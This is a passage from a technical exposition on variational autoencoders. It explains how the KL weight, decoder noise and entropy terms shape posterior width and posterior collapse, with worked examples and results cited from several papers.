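| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the decoder's squared slope stayed at 3, a KL weight of $\beta = 4$ would give $q$ a variance of only 0.57, and no finite $\beta$ would make $q$ equal to the prior. When the decoder also learns, $q$ collapses to the prior at $\beta = 4$.

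The reverse KL is zero at $\beta = 4$ because the exact posterior also equals the prior there. If the data came from a process with a squared slope of 3 and a noise variance of 1, the collapsed $q$ is 2.31 nats away from the posterior under that process. Sikka and colleagues therefore keep these two errors separate. In a linear model with two latent variables, they found that the inference error does not consistently rise or fall as $\beta$ increases.

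With more dimensions, the same calculation applies along each principal direction of the data. The data's variance along each direction is an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ of their covariance matrix, and the corresponding posterior variance is $\beta\eta^2/\lambda_i$ if $\lambda_i$ exceeds $\beta\eta^2$, and 1 otherwise. For example, if $\beta\eta^2 = 1$, data variances of 4, 2 and 0.5 give posterior variances of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Raising $\beta\eta^2$ collapses the latent dimensions one at a time, starting with the directions in which the data vary least.

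### The threshold for complete collapse

In the linear model, all dimensions collapse once $\beta\eta^2$ exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data covariance. *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same threshold without assuming linear networks. It starts from the collapsed solution, where the decoder outputs the average image for every $z$ and the encoder outputs the prior for every image, and checks whether a small change can improve the objective.

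One direction of the data, with variance $\lambda$, is enough to show the calculation. Let the encoder's mean change from 0 to $b\,x/\sqrt{\lambda}$, where $x$ is the distance from the average, and let the decoder add $az$ to its output. For small $a$ and $b$, the objective changes by

$$\frac{ab\sqrt{\lambda}}{\eta^2} - \frac{a^2}{2\eta^2} - \frac{\beta b^2}{2}.$$

The best decoder response is $a = b\sqrt{\lambda}$, which leaves a change of $\tfrac{1}{2}b^2(\lambda/\eta^2 - \beta)$. This is positive only if $\lambda > \beta\eta^2$. Li and colleagues reach the same condition after allowing small nonlinear changes to the decoder and to the encoder's mean and width.

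The derivation assumes Gaussian data, a standard normal prior, a Gaussian encoder without correlations, and a Gaussian decoder with the same fixed noise for every pixel. Its main limitation is that it considers only small changes from the collapsed solution, so a much better solution could exist farther away.

For example, suppose 99% of observations are 0 and 1% are 10. Their variance is 0.99, so with $\eta^2 = 1.1$ and $\beta = 1$ the collapsed solution is stable, and its squared-error term averages 0.45 nats per observation. Now let the decoder output 10 when $z > 5$ and 0 otherwise. The encoder can output the prior for the common value and a Gaussian with mean 6 and standard deviation 0.3 for the rare one. The KL is 18.75 nats for a rare observation, or 0.19 on average, and almost no squared error remains. This solution has a lower loss, but an optimizer that starts near collapse is unlikely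 to find it.

Li and colleagues tested the threshold on three nonlinear VAEs.

| Data | Networks | Setting varied | Predicted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian data in 8 dimensions | Fully connected | η² | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, reduced to 8 × 8 grey pixels | Fully connected | η² | 23.78 |
| Fashion-MNIST images of clothing | Convolutional | β, with η² = 1 | 22.15 |

In all three tests, the KL to the prior fell to about zero and the average posterior variances rose to 1 near the predicted value. The latent dimensions also appeared to collapse at different noise levels, as in the linear model. None of the tests targeted data with rare, distant clusters.

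### Decoder noise has the same effect as the KL weight

The formulas for the width and the threshold contain $\beta$ and $\eta^2$ only as a product. When $\eta^2$ is fixed, training maximizes the average of

$$-\frac{\|x - f(z)\|^2}{2\eta^2} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p(z)),$$

where $f(z)$ is the decoder's mean output. Dividing by $\beta$ gives the ordinary ELBO for a decoder with noise $\beta\eta^2$, apart from a constant. A KL weight of 4 with a noise variance of 1 therefore has the same best encoder and decoder mean as a weight of 1 with a noise variance of 4. The two models still assign different probabilities to the data, because their noise differs.

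An experiment by Dang and colleagues shows both effects. They trained nonlinear VAEs to predict three quarters of an MNIST handwritten digit from the remaining quarter. The first run had $\beta = 0.25$ and $\eta = 0.5$, and the second had $\beta = 1$ and $\eta = 0.25$, so $\beta\eta^2$ was 0.0625 in both. (Their appendix gives $\eta = 1$ for the runs that varied $\beta$, but the results indicate 0.5.) The KL to the prior was similar, at 18.9 and 17.6 nats, and the encoder used 56% and 50% of the latent dimensions, but the test log-likelihoods were −177 and +143.

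Many programs have no explicit $\eta^2$ and minimize the squared error plus a weighted KL. Catoni, Martos and colleagues (2024) state in *Remedying Uncertainty Representations in Visual Inference Through Explaining-Away Variational Autoencoders* that this weight equals $2\beta\eta^2$, citing a 2021 paper on calibrated decoders by Rybkin, Daniilidis and Levine. A weight of 1 corresponds to $\beta\eta^2 = 0.5$ if the program sums the squared error over pixels, but to 392 if it averages over the 784 pixels of a Fashion-MNIST image. That is far above the threshold of 22.15 for the images as Li and colleagues scaled them, so replacing the sum with an average can cause collapse.

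Training can also adjust $\eta^2$. The best value is then the average squared error per pixel, including the error due to noise in the code. Suppose the data have variances of 4, 0.5 and 0.5 in three directions, and the model is linear with one latent variable. At the optimum, the squared error is $\beta\eta^2$ in the direction that the latent variable encodes and 0.5 in each of the others, so

$$3\eta^2 = \beta\eta^2 + 1, \qquad \eta^2 = \frac{1}{3-\beta}.$$

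At $\beta = 1$, the learned noise is 0.5 and the posterior variance is $0.5/4 = 0.125$. At $\beta = 2$, the learned noise is 1 and the posterior variance is 0.5. Doubling the KL weight quadruples the posterior variance because the learned noise also doubles. If the noise were fixed at 0.5, the posterior variance would only double.

Decoder noise can also cause posterior collapse, so the KL term is not always to blame. In *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) relate linear VAEs to probabilistic principal component analysis, which explains data by a few directions of variation plus noise. They prove that the ELBO of a linear VAE has no spurious local maxima beyond those of the log-likelihood. For example, if the decoder's noise variance is fixed at 5 and the data have a variance of 4, the noise is more than enough to explain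 all the variation. Even exact maximum likelihood, with no variational approximation, then sets the decoder's slope to zero. Lucas and colleagues found that the linear analysis was also predictive for deep, nonlinear VAEs with Gaussian decoders.

### Exact posteriors that adapt to the encoder

The ELBO is the log-likelihood minus the reverse KL between $q$ and the exact posterior, so training can raise the bound by changing the decoder to make the exact posterior easier for $q$ to match.

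A linear VAE can adapt in this way by rotating the decoder's latent axes. The rotation does not change the probabilities that the model assigns to the data, because a standard normal prior is the same after any rotation. Training settles on axes along which the exact posterior has no correlations, and a mean-field $q$ then fits it exactly. In the two-room example, the sum and difference of the temperatures would have been suitable axes, because they are independent under the exact posterior.

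Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured how the exact posteriors of nonlinear VAEs adapt to the form of $q$. They trained some models with a mean-field Gaussian $q$ and others with a more flexible $q$ that could represent correlations and curved shapes. Then, without the encoders, they fitted the best mean-field Gaussian to the exact posterior for each of 1,000 training images. The remaining reverse KL measures how far the exact posteriors are from mean-field Gaussians.

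They also compared training with and without entropy annealing, which multiplies the ELBO's entropy term by a factor that rises from 0 to 1, in this case over the first 400 passes through the data. The table gives the remaining reverse KL in nats, calculated from their estimates of the log evidence and the bound.

| Data | q used in training | With annealing | Without annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
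| MNIST | Mean-field Gaussian | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| MNIST | Flexible | 24.6 | 2.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Mean-field Gaussian | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Flexible | 35.1 | 2.9 |

With annealing, only the models trained with a mean-field $q$ had exact posteriors close to mean-field Gaussians. Without annealing, even the models with a flexible $q$ ended up with nearly Gaussian posteriors. A plausible reason for the difference is that annealing puts a small weight on entropy early in training, which keeps $q$ too narrow to cover enough of latent space to penalize a complicated exact posterior.

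Models with simpler posteriors can fit the data less well. On Fashion-MNIST, the estimated log evidence was about 5 nats lower without annealing for both kinds of $q$, although on MNIST it changed by at most 0.6 nats. The decoder also needs enough capacity to adapt. With a mean-field $q$ on MNIST, the remaining reverse KL was 3.9 nats for a decoder with no hidden layers, 1.8 with two and 1.6 with four.

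Even when the exact posterior is easy to match, the encoder may not output the best $q$. For the annealed mean-field models, Cremer and colleagues found that the encoder's output gave a lower ELBO than the best mean-field Gaussian, by 1.3 nats on MNIST and 4.2 on Fashion-MNIST. On a simplified version of CIFAR-10, the shortfall was 37.5 nats, compared with 14.8 from the mean-field assumption itself. These figures include errors in the mean as well as the width. Larger encoders reduced the shortfall to 1.1 nats on MNIST and 3.1 on Fashion-MNIST.

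### Whether the width follows real uncertainty

A blurred or ambiguous image should usually leave more uncertainty about its latent variables than a clear one. Catoni and colleagues tested whether the encoder gives unclear images wider posteriors, measuring width as the posterior standard deviation averaged over the latent dimensions. The prior's width on this scale is 1.

One test used a nearly uninformative image, the average of all the MNIST digits. A standard VAE gave this image a posterior width of 0.17, and 49% of real digits had wider posteriors. The encoder thus assigned about as much uncertainty to the average image as to a typical digit. For chest X-rays with increasing blur or noise, the width stayed low and almost constant even after the images had become unrecognizable.

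Their alternative, the Explaining-Away VAE, has an extra positive latent variable $s$ that multiplies the decoder's output. If the decoder is linear with noise $\eta^2$, the variance in dimension $j$ becomes

$$\sigma_j^2 = \frac{1}{1 + s^2\|u_j\|^2/\eta^2}.$$

With a squared slope of 3 and a noise variance of 1, the posterior variance is 0.25 when $s = 1$ and 0.97 when $s = 0.1$. The encoder infers $s$ from the image. In a simplified linear analysis, $s$ is small when the image has low contrast or when the decoder cannot reconstruct it well, and the posteriors of the other latent variables then widen towards the prior.

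The average of the digit images had a posterior width of 0.36 in this model, and only about one real digit in 10,000 had a wider posterior. Blurring X-rays or adding noise to them also increased the width. The improvement was smaller for the average of a set of small X-rays, which looks more like a real image. In this model, 12% of real images had wider posteriors than that average, compared with 33% in the standard VAE.

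To test ambiguous images, Catoni and colleagues gradually blended a typical image of one digit into a typical image of another, for all 45 pairs of digits. The posterior's width should peak near the middle of each sequence. It did for 14 pairs in the standard VAE and 44 in the Explaining-Away VAE. A classifier trained on codes from the Explaining-Away VAE was also less certain about the intermediate images.

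These tests check whether the width changes in a sensible direction, not whether it matches the width of the exact posterior. A constant width can be correct for the model the VAE has learned. In a linear Gaussian VAE, for example, the exact posterior is as wide for a blank image as for a clear one. Fixing this requires a model in which contrast affects the uncertainty, because a better approximation would still have a constant width. The control experiments are consistent with this explanation. Training with several samples from $q$ per image did not correct the standard VAE's response to contrast, and random dropout in the encoder did not correct its widths for average, blended or unfamiliar images.

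Even the exact posterior need not be wide for an unfamiliar image, because it assumes that the image came from the model. After training on MNIST, the standard VAE gave X-rays and images with shuffled pixels posteriors about as wide as those for digits, and reconstructed them as digit-like shapes. The Explaining-Away VAE gave them wider posteriors. But when Catoni and colleagues trained both models on small X-rays and tested them on digits and clothing, the two performed about equally well, and neither model's posterior width came close to the prior's.

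## What a posterior that is too wide costs the latent code

A VAE's decoder receives the encoder's mean plus noise, and a wider posterior adds more noise. How much information the latent code loses depends on how far apart the means of different inputs are.

### Each latent dimension as a noisy channel

Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, treat each latent dimension as a communication channel. The signal is the encoder's mean $\mu(x)$, which varies across inputs with variance $S$, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. If $\sigma$ is the same for every input, the information in the code is the entropy of $z$ minus the entropy of the noise. The variance of $z$ is $S + \sigma^2$, and no distribution with that variance has more entropy than a Gaussian, so

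$$I(x;z) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\log\big(2\pi e(S+\sigma^2)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi e\,\sigma^2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\!\left(1 + \frac{S}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

*Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics* (Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes, 2026) proves that the bound is exact only if the means are Gaussian. Suppose half the inputs have mean 1 and half have mean −1, so $S = 1$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the bound is 2.31 nats, but the code can reveal only which half an input belongs to, which is at most $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, of information.

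When the aggregate posterior matches a prior with variance 1, $S + \sigma^2 = 1$ and the formula reduces to $-\log\sigma$, as Demisse (2026) points out in *λ-VAE*. The last column of the table converts the information into the number of equally likely values it could distinguish.

| σ | Variance of the means | Information (nats) | Distinguishable values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 2.30 | 10 |
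| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 1.1 |

The information a dimension carries depends on both the width of its posterior and the variance of its posterior means. A dimension with $\sigma = 0.5$ carries only 0.02 nats if the variance of its means is 0.01.

A low-capacity code loses some kinds of detail before others. Burgess and colleagues trained a model to draw simple white shapes from their true position, size, type and rotation, with a learned amount of noise on each. During training, they raised the target for the total KL to the prior from 0.5 to 25 nats. This KL is an upper limit on the information in the code. At 3.1 nats, the model reproduced only the position. Size had appeared by 7.3 nats, the type of shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8.

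Burgess and colleagues explain this order by how many pixels each error changes. Drawing a shape slightly out of place gets many pixels wrong, whereas two different shapes of the same size in the same place have most of their pixels in common. The code would therefore lose the information needed to classify shapes well before it lost their position.

### Overlap between posteriors

Suppose two equally common images have posterior means of −0.5 and 0.5. If $\sigma = 0.1$, the posteriors hardly overlap, and we can almost always tell from a sample which image it came from. The best guess of the image is wrong 16% of the time at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 29% of the time at $\sigma = 0.9$.

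The decoder has to produce an output for every $z$, including those that several images could have produced. Rezende and Viola (2018), in *Taming VAEs*, show that the best output for a Gaussian decoder is a weighted average of the training images,

$$g(z) = \sum_i w_i(z)\,x_i, \qquad w_i(z) = \frac{q(z|x_i)}{\sum_j q(z|x_j)}.$$

In the example with $\sigma = 0.5$, the output for a code of 0.25 is a blend of the two images, with a weight of 0.73 on the nearer one and 0.27 on the other. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives an equivalent formula and attributes the blurry images VAEs often produce to this averaging. Rezende and Viola likewise reject the common view that the Gaussian likelihood alone is responsible. The two explanations are connected, though, because a Gaussian decoder with more noise leads to wider posteriors.

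Overlap also has a benefit, because training under pressure to overlap tends to place similar images close together in latent space. Where two images are equally likely, the decoder outputs their average, and the squared error for each image is a quarter of the squared distance between them. Confusing similar images therefore adds little error.

Burgess and colleagues illustrated this with images of a single blob at different positions. With a KL weight of 1, the VAE spread the blob's two coordinates over four latent dimensions. Small steps in latent space usually moved the blob slightly, but at some boundaries it jumped, and reconstructions near those boundaries sometimes contained two blobs. With a weight of 150, the model used two dimensions and the blob moved smoothly. This toy data set has only two factors, so the experiment shows the effect but not how strong it is for photographs.

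If posteriors don't overlap at all, a code can identify every training image and still have no useful arrangement. Rezende and Viola consider a VAE with unlimited capacity whose posteriors can have any shape. Its best solution divides the latent space into $n$ separate regions of prior probability $1/n$, one for each of the $n$ training images. Each image's posterior is the prior restricted to its own region. The aggregate posterior equals the prior, and the code carries $\log n$ nats, or 11 nats for 60,000 images. But any division into regions of equal probability is equally good, so neighbouring regions can belong to unrelated images.

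Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, compare such a code to a lookup table. They argue that latent space loses its meaning with too little or too much overlap, and that the right amount depends on the size of the data set and the noise in the process that generated it.

Gaussian posteriors can't tile the space exactly, so narrow ones leave gaps between them. The ELBO doesn't constrain the decoder's output in these gaps, and a $z$ drawn from the prior to generate a new image can land in one. Demisse compared two levels of reduced sampling noise on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters. The lower noise level gave sharp reconstructions but clearly worse images from random draws. So a user who only wants to reconstruct or store images can accept less overlap than one who wants to generate or interpolate.

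### How collapse feeds itself

Demisse attributes posterior collapse to a reconstruction gradient that vanishes as the posterior widens and to information lost in sampling, two causes that reinforce each other.

The derivative of the ELBO with respect to $\sigma$ is

$$g + \frac{1}{\sigma} - \sigma,$$

where $g$ is the reconstruction gradient, which is usually negative. The other two terms come from the KL and push $\sigma$ towards 1. Their sum is 1.5 at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 0.21 at $\sigma = 0.9$, and close to 1 it is about $2(1-\sigma)$.

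Suppose the size of $g$ shrinks in proportion to $(1-\sigma)^\alpha$ as $\sigma$ approaches 1. If $\alpha$ is greater than 1, $g$ fades faster than the push from the KL, and a dimension close to collapse will collapse completely. For example, if the size of $g$ is $2(1-\sigma)^2$, it is 0.02 at $\sigma = 0.9$, about a tenth of the push from the KL.

A linear VAE is the borderline case, with $\alpha = 1$. If the aggregate posterior has variance 1 and the decoder always has the best slope for the current $\sigma$, the size of the reconstruction gradient relative to the KL gradient is $\sigma^2$ times the data variance, divided by the decoder's noise variance. When the noise variance exceeds the data variance, the KL gradient is larger at every width below 1 and the dimension collapses, which matches the threshold Li and colleagues derived. Collapse therefore does not require $\alpha$ to exceed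 1.

The other cause is the sampling step. When the noise it adds is large compared with the variation in the means, improving the encoder barely improves the reconstruction. Demisse measures the loss as the information in the encoder's outputs minus the information in the sampled code. Clapham and colleagues note that a continuous input and its exact mean generally share infinite information, so this difference is hard to interpret as an absolute number. The direction of the effect is still clear from the channel formula.

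Together, the two causes form a loop:

1. The KL pushes $\sigma$ up, and the code carries less information.
2. The decoder's output comes to depend less on that dimension.
3. The reconstruction gradient weakens, so $\sigma$ rises further.

The means also shrink towards zero, since the KL penalizes an aggregate variance above 1. If the aggregate variance stays at 1, raising $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the signal-to-noise ratio from 3 to 0.23.

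Demisse trained a small VAE on artificial clusters stretched along one axis. In the dimension that collapsed, the reconstruction gradient fell to zero before $\sigma$ reached 1, as this account predicts. However, the simple balance of forces does not predict the critical ratio. A dimension that has settled without collapsing should have equal forces, a ratio of 1, but on CIFAR-10 photographs the ratio that separated active from collapsed dimensions was about 0.006. Demisse attributes the difference to training the encoder and decoder together. The ratio is still a useful indicator, with 99.8% accuracy in the CIFAR-10 test.

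Some dimensions collapse because nothing is left in the data for them to encode. Clapham and colleagues found that a VAE with ten latent dimensions used all of them on MNIST, while one with 128 used only about 11. A large number of collapsed dimensions therefore does not by itself mean that information has been lost.

### Why strong decoders leave the code unused

An autoregressive decoder predicts each pixel or word from the ones before it as well as from $z$. A sufficiently powerful one can represent any distribution over images or sentences without using $z$ at all. Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*, show that collapse can then be the best solution, and not only an accident of training. Their argument uses the inequality

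$$-\,\text{average ELBO} \;\ge\; H(x) + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x))\big],$$

where $H(x)$ is the entropy of the data, the lowest average cost that any model can reach. If the decoder reaches this limit without $z$, the exact posterior equals the prior, and an encoder that outputs the prior adds no cost. A model that uses $z$ can't do better, and it does worse whenever $q$ fails to match the exact posterior.

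The same trade-off applies to a decoder that falls short of the limit. Suppose that without $z$ its loss is 2 nats above $H(x)$, and that an informative code would remove this excess. Using the code lowers the loss only if the mismatch between $q$ and the exact posterior adds less than 2 nats.

The code therefore receives only what the decoder can't model from context. Chen and colleagues used this by restricting the decoder to a small window of neighbouring pixels. The decoder could model texture from this window, but the overall shape of an object had to come from $z$.

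Demisse's account leads to the same expectation for a different reason, which is that the reconstruction gradient of an autoregressive decoder should vanish especially fast. When Demisse replaced a decoder that treats pixels as independent with PixelCNN, an autoregressive network, the number of collapsed latent dimensions on CIFAR-10 rose from 173 to 378 out of 512. The code became less informative even though the model of the images improved from 4.645 to 3.518 bits per dimension, where lower is better.

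A second PixelCNN model, with reduced sampling noise, had no collapsed dimensions and scored 3.494. Measured by gradients, the log-likelihood was six times as sensitive to this model's latent code as to the first model's. The two scores may not be strictly comparable, because the second model's objective computes the KL for a wider posterior than the one that supplies the codes. Even so, a good score is weak evidence that a model uses its latent code.

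Text models have had this problem since the first attempts to combine VAEs with autoregressive decoders. *Autoregressivity in the Latent Space of a GP-VAE Language Model* (2025) still describes the latent variables of such models as unused unless training includes measures against collapse.

### Collapse for some inputs only

A latent dimension can be active for some inputs while its posterior equals the prior for others. Suppose a dimension encodes whether a person in a photograph wears glasses and what kind. Its KL to the prior is 3 nats for the one photograph in ten with glasses and zero for the rest. The average KL is 0.3 nats, the same as for a dimension with a KL of 0.3 nats on every photograph. This dimension would count as collapsed if collapse were defined as a KL near zero for at least 90% of inputs.

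Song, Kim and Lee (2025) argue in *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs* that a single threshold on the KL is unsuitable because some inputs need almost no latent information for a good reconstruction and others need a lot. They propose a threshold that depends on the input, but their formal definition gives every training image the same threshold and lowers it only for inputs away from the data.

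### Measuring collapse

The most common measure is the number of active units, which Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov introduced in 2016. A dimension is active if the variance of its posterior mean across the data ($S$ in the channel formula) exceeds 0.01. Other researchers use the average KL to the prior in each dimension, or estimate the mutual information between the input and the code. These measures can disagree, as four hypothetical dimensions with Gaussian or constant means show.

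| Variance of the means | σ | Active unit | Average KL (nats) | Information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.5 | No | 0.32 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 1 | Yes | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | No | 4.11 | 1.97 |

The second dimension has a KL above zero because its width differs from the prior's, but its posterior is the same for every input. The fourth is informative despite its small means because its noise is even smaller. Training would normally enlarge both the means and the noise of such a dimension to reduce the KL, which is why the active-unit rule works for ordinary VAEs. The rule is less reliable for models that don't fix the scale of the code.

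Mutual information would be the most direct measure, but it is difficult to estimate. Across Song and colleagues' models of handwritten digits, clothing and faces, the average KL ranged from 7 to 459 nats, while the estimated mutual information stayed between 3.8 and 4.0. An estimate that compares $N$ images with one another can't reliably exceed $\log N$, and $\log 50$ is 3.91. The estimates may therefore be close together because of this limit, rather than because the codes carry similar amounts of information.

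Clapham and colleagues compared the active-unit rule with a criterion based on the entropy of the encoder's mean. They trained 180 models, covering four types of autoencoder, three image data sets, five settings and three random seeds. In 96 of the models, the dimensions split clearly into a collapsed group and an active group. The two criteria disagreed on 52 (less than 1%) of the roughly 5,900 dimensions in these models.

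The gap between the groups was so large that almost any threshold inside it would have given the same result. But both criteria measure how much the mean varies, whereas a Gaussian's entropy depends only on its variance. The agreement between the criteria supports the threshold of 0.01, but it doesn't show that either criterion detects everything a dimension contains.

### What collapsed dimensions still contain

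To test the latent code's contents directly, Clapham and colleagues rescaled every dimension of the encoder's mean to the same variance and trained a linear classifier to predict each image's label from the result. As a control, they replaced the collapsed dimensions with random noise. One of the data sets, smallNORB, contains photographs of toys in five categories.

| Model and data | Active dimensions only | With collapsed dimensions | With random noise instead |
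|---|---|---|---|
| VAE with a KL weight, smallNORB | 54.1% | 60.5% | 53.4% |
| Identifiable VAE, smallNORB | 63.8% | 96.7% | 61.2% |
| Identifiable VAE, simple shapes | 43.1% | 80.1% | 42.0% |

Rescaling does not create information, because a linear classifier can get the same effect from larger weights. When Clapham and colleagues relaxed the penalty on large weights, accuracy for the identifiable VAE on smallNORB without rescaling was within 0.4 percentage points of accuracy with rescaling.

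For the identifiable VAE, the large gains might occur only because the classifier is recovering the label, which the encoder receives as an input and on which the prior depends. However, the collapsed dimensions also improved predictions of properties unrelated to the label. For the simple shapes, accuracy rose from 41.0% to 51.2% for size and from 17.1% to 23.0% for position. A VAE with a KL weight, 128 latent dimensions and no access to labels also had information about size, rotation and position in its 118 collapsed dimensions. That result comes from a single model, and all the experiments used convolutional networks and images.

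These results contradict the claim that collapsed dimensions are empty, but only if the claim refers to the encoder's means. In a collapsed dimension, the average means of different classes are about 0.01 apart and the posterior's standard deviation is about 1, so a single sample would pick the correct one of two such classes 50.2% of the time. On smallNORB, when Clapham and colleagues used sampled codes instead of means, accuracy from the identifiable VAE's collapsed dimensions fell from 87.5% to 20.1%, which is no better than chance.

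The decoder receives only samples, so these dimensions contribute almost nothing to reconstruction. Consistent with this, Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov found that removing inactive dimensions changed the test log-likelihood by less than 0.06 nats. But many later tasks use the encoder's means, and deleting the same dimensions can discard information those tasks could use.

Whether a dimension counts as collapsed also depends on the definition. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) describes a collapsed latent variable as one that carries no information beyond what the prior already encodes. In an identifiable VAE, the prior encodes the label, so a dimension that reveals only the label would still count as collapsed. A dimension whose mean also reveals an object's size or position would fit that description less easily.

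## Changing the weight on entropy in the training objective

The ELBO contains the entropy of $q$ with a weight of 1, so changing that weight is an obvious way to widen or narrow a posterior. Changing the KL weight $\beta$ does this indirectly, because the KL to the prior contains the entropy. But it also changes how strongly the objective pulls the code toward the prior.

### The entropy inside the KL weight

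Splitting the KL into its cross-entropy and its entropy turns the $\beta$-weighted objective into

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x|z)] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(z)] + \beta H(q).$$

Mathieu and colleagues rewrite the middle term. Raising the prior to the power $\beta$ and dividing by $F_\beta = \int p(z)^\beta dz$ gives a new density $f_\beta(z)$, so $\beta \log p(z) = \log f_\beta(z) + \log F_\beta$. One unit of entropy combines with $\log f_\beta$ to form a KL to the new prior, and $\beta - 1$ units are left over:

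$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x|z)] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,f_\beta)}_{\text{ELBO with prior } f_\beta} + (\beta - 1)H(q) + \log F_\beta.$$

The last term is a constant. If the prior is standard normal, $f_\beta$ is a Gaussian with variance $1/\beta$. A KL weight above 1 therefore sharpens the prior and adds an entropy bonus.

In the thermometer example, the exact posterior has mean 1 and variance 0.25. Doubling only the weight on entropy leaves the mean at 1 and doubles the variance to 0.5. Doubling the weight on the whole KL term gives a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.4, because it also sharpens the prior, which pulls the mean towards the usual temperature and offsets part of the increase in variance.

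In a VAE, the sharper prior also controls the scale of the codes. Suppose the encoder multiplies every mean and standard deviation by 10, and the decoder divides its input by 10. This raises the entropy of $q$ by $\log 10$ per dimension but doesn't change the reconstructions or the information in the code. If the objective contained only the reconstruction term and an entropy bonus, training could keep raising the entropy without limit by rescaling the codes. The noise and the distances between the means would grow in proportion, so the posteriors would overlap no more than before.

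An ordinary ELBO limits this growth because its cross-entropy term penalizes codes far from zero. An added entropy bonus still enlarges the codes somewhat. For a Gaussian prior and encoder, Mathieu and colleagues prove that the $\beta$-weighted objective is equivalent, up to a rescaling of the codes, to the ordinary ELBO plus $\tfrac{\beta-1}{2}\log|S|$, where $S$ is the covariance of $q$. The codes are $\sqrt{\beta}$ times larger under the ELBO with the added term. The table applies this result to the earlier linear VAE, with a data variance of 4 and a decoder noise of 1.

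| Objective | Variance of the means | Variance of q | Variance of the aggregate posterior | Information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELBO | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.69 |
| KL weight of 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.35 |
| ELBO plus H(q) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.35 |

The entropy bonus quadruples the variance of $q$, but the signal-to-noise ratio falls only from 3 to 1 because the means also spread out. Changing the KL weight instead produces the same ratio with codes that still match the standard normal prior. The entropy of $q$ is therefore a poor guide to how informative a code is unless the code's scale is fixed.

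Researchers first used large KL weights to get disentangled codes, in which each dimension encodes one property, such as size or position. The decomposition gives a reason to doubt that a large weight directly disentangles the codes. With a standard normal prior, rotating all the codes leaves the objective unchanged, as in the linear VAE, although a mean-field $q$ can still favour some axes. On images of simple shapes, Mathieu and colleagues found that raising $\beta$ with this prior did not improve a standard disentanglement score. Priors with a different variance in each dimension gave better scores at the same reconstruction error.

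A large $\beta$ can even pull the aggregate posterior away from the prior. Mathieu and colleagues trained a VAE on points arranged in four spirals, with a prior made of four Gaussian clusters. As $\beta$ grew, every posterior approached the same Gaussian, and an average of identical Gaussians can't have four clusters. Adding a separate penalty on the divergence between the aggregate posterior and the prior always improved the match. $\beta$ controlled how much the individual posteriors overlapped, while the weight on the penalty controlled the shape of the aggregate posterior.

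### Extra entropy for corrupted inputs

Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks*, put extra weight on entropy alone by using the ELBO plus $\gamma H(q)$ as the objective. Their networks multiply the signal at each hidden unit by a random variable. Only these multipliers have a variational posterior $q$, which is a Gaussian or a mixture of Gaussians. The network's weights have single values.

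Maximizing the objective fits $q$ to a tempered posterior, which is the exact posterior raised to the power $1/(1+\gamma)$ and renormalized. A positive $\gamma$ makes this target flatter, or "hot". If the exact posterior is Gaussian, its variance grows by a factor of $1+\gamma$, as in the thermometer example. The cross-entropy with the prior keeps its ordinary weight and limits the scale of the multipliers.

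Trinh and colleagues wanted to prepare networks for corrupted inputs, rather than to match the exact posterior or produce a useful code. Random multipliers shift a network's activations, as do blur and noise in an image, so they reasoned that training with more varied shifts would help. As a first check, they trained two kinds of network on CIFAR-10, one with multipliers whose standard deviations started at about 0.16 and the other at about 0.32. They tested both on 19 types of corruption at five levels of severity. The higher-entropy networks, which started at 0.32, assigned higher probability to the correct labels at every level and on clean images.

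Increasing $\gamma$ on CIFAR-100 improved performance up to a point and then made it worse. The best $\gamma$ was larger for more severe corruptions, and settings that helped with severe corruption reduced performance on clean images. No single value works best for all inputs, so a user has to guess in advance how badly the inputs will be corrupted.

Extra entropy also made wrong labels harder to memorize. When Trinh and colleagues replaced some of the CIFAR-10 training labels with wrong ones, raising $\gamma$ increased the loss on the wrong labels much faster than the loss on the correct ones, and results on clean test images improved.

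The entropy-weighted networks had lower error and better log-likelihood than three strong alternatives on CIFAR-100 and on TinyImageNet, a larger set of photographs. On CIFAR-10, SWAG did best, a method that fits a Gaussian to the weights an optimizer visits late in training. On clean CIFAR-100 images, the entropy-weighted networks were less well calibrated than the alternatives, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy less closely. As the corruption increased, their calibration held up while the alternatives' deteriorated quickly. A posterior that is too wide for familiar inputs and about right for unfamiliar ones would produce this pattern.

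### Keeping the KL above zero

In a VAE with a powerful decoder, the posterior usually has too much entropy, and its KL divergence from the prior falls to zero. Several methods try to prevent this by weakening or limiting the KL term.

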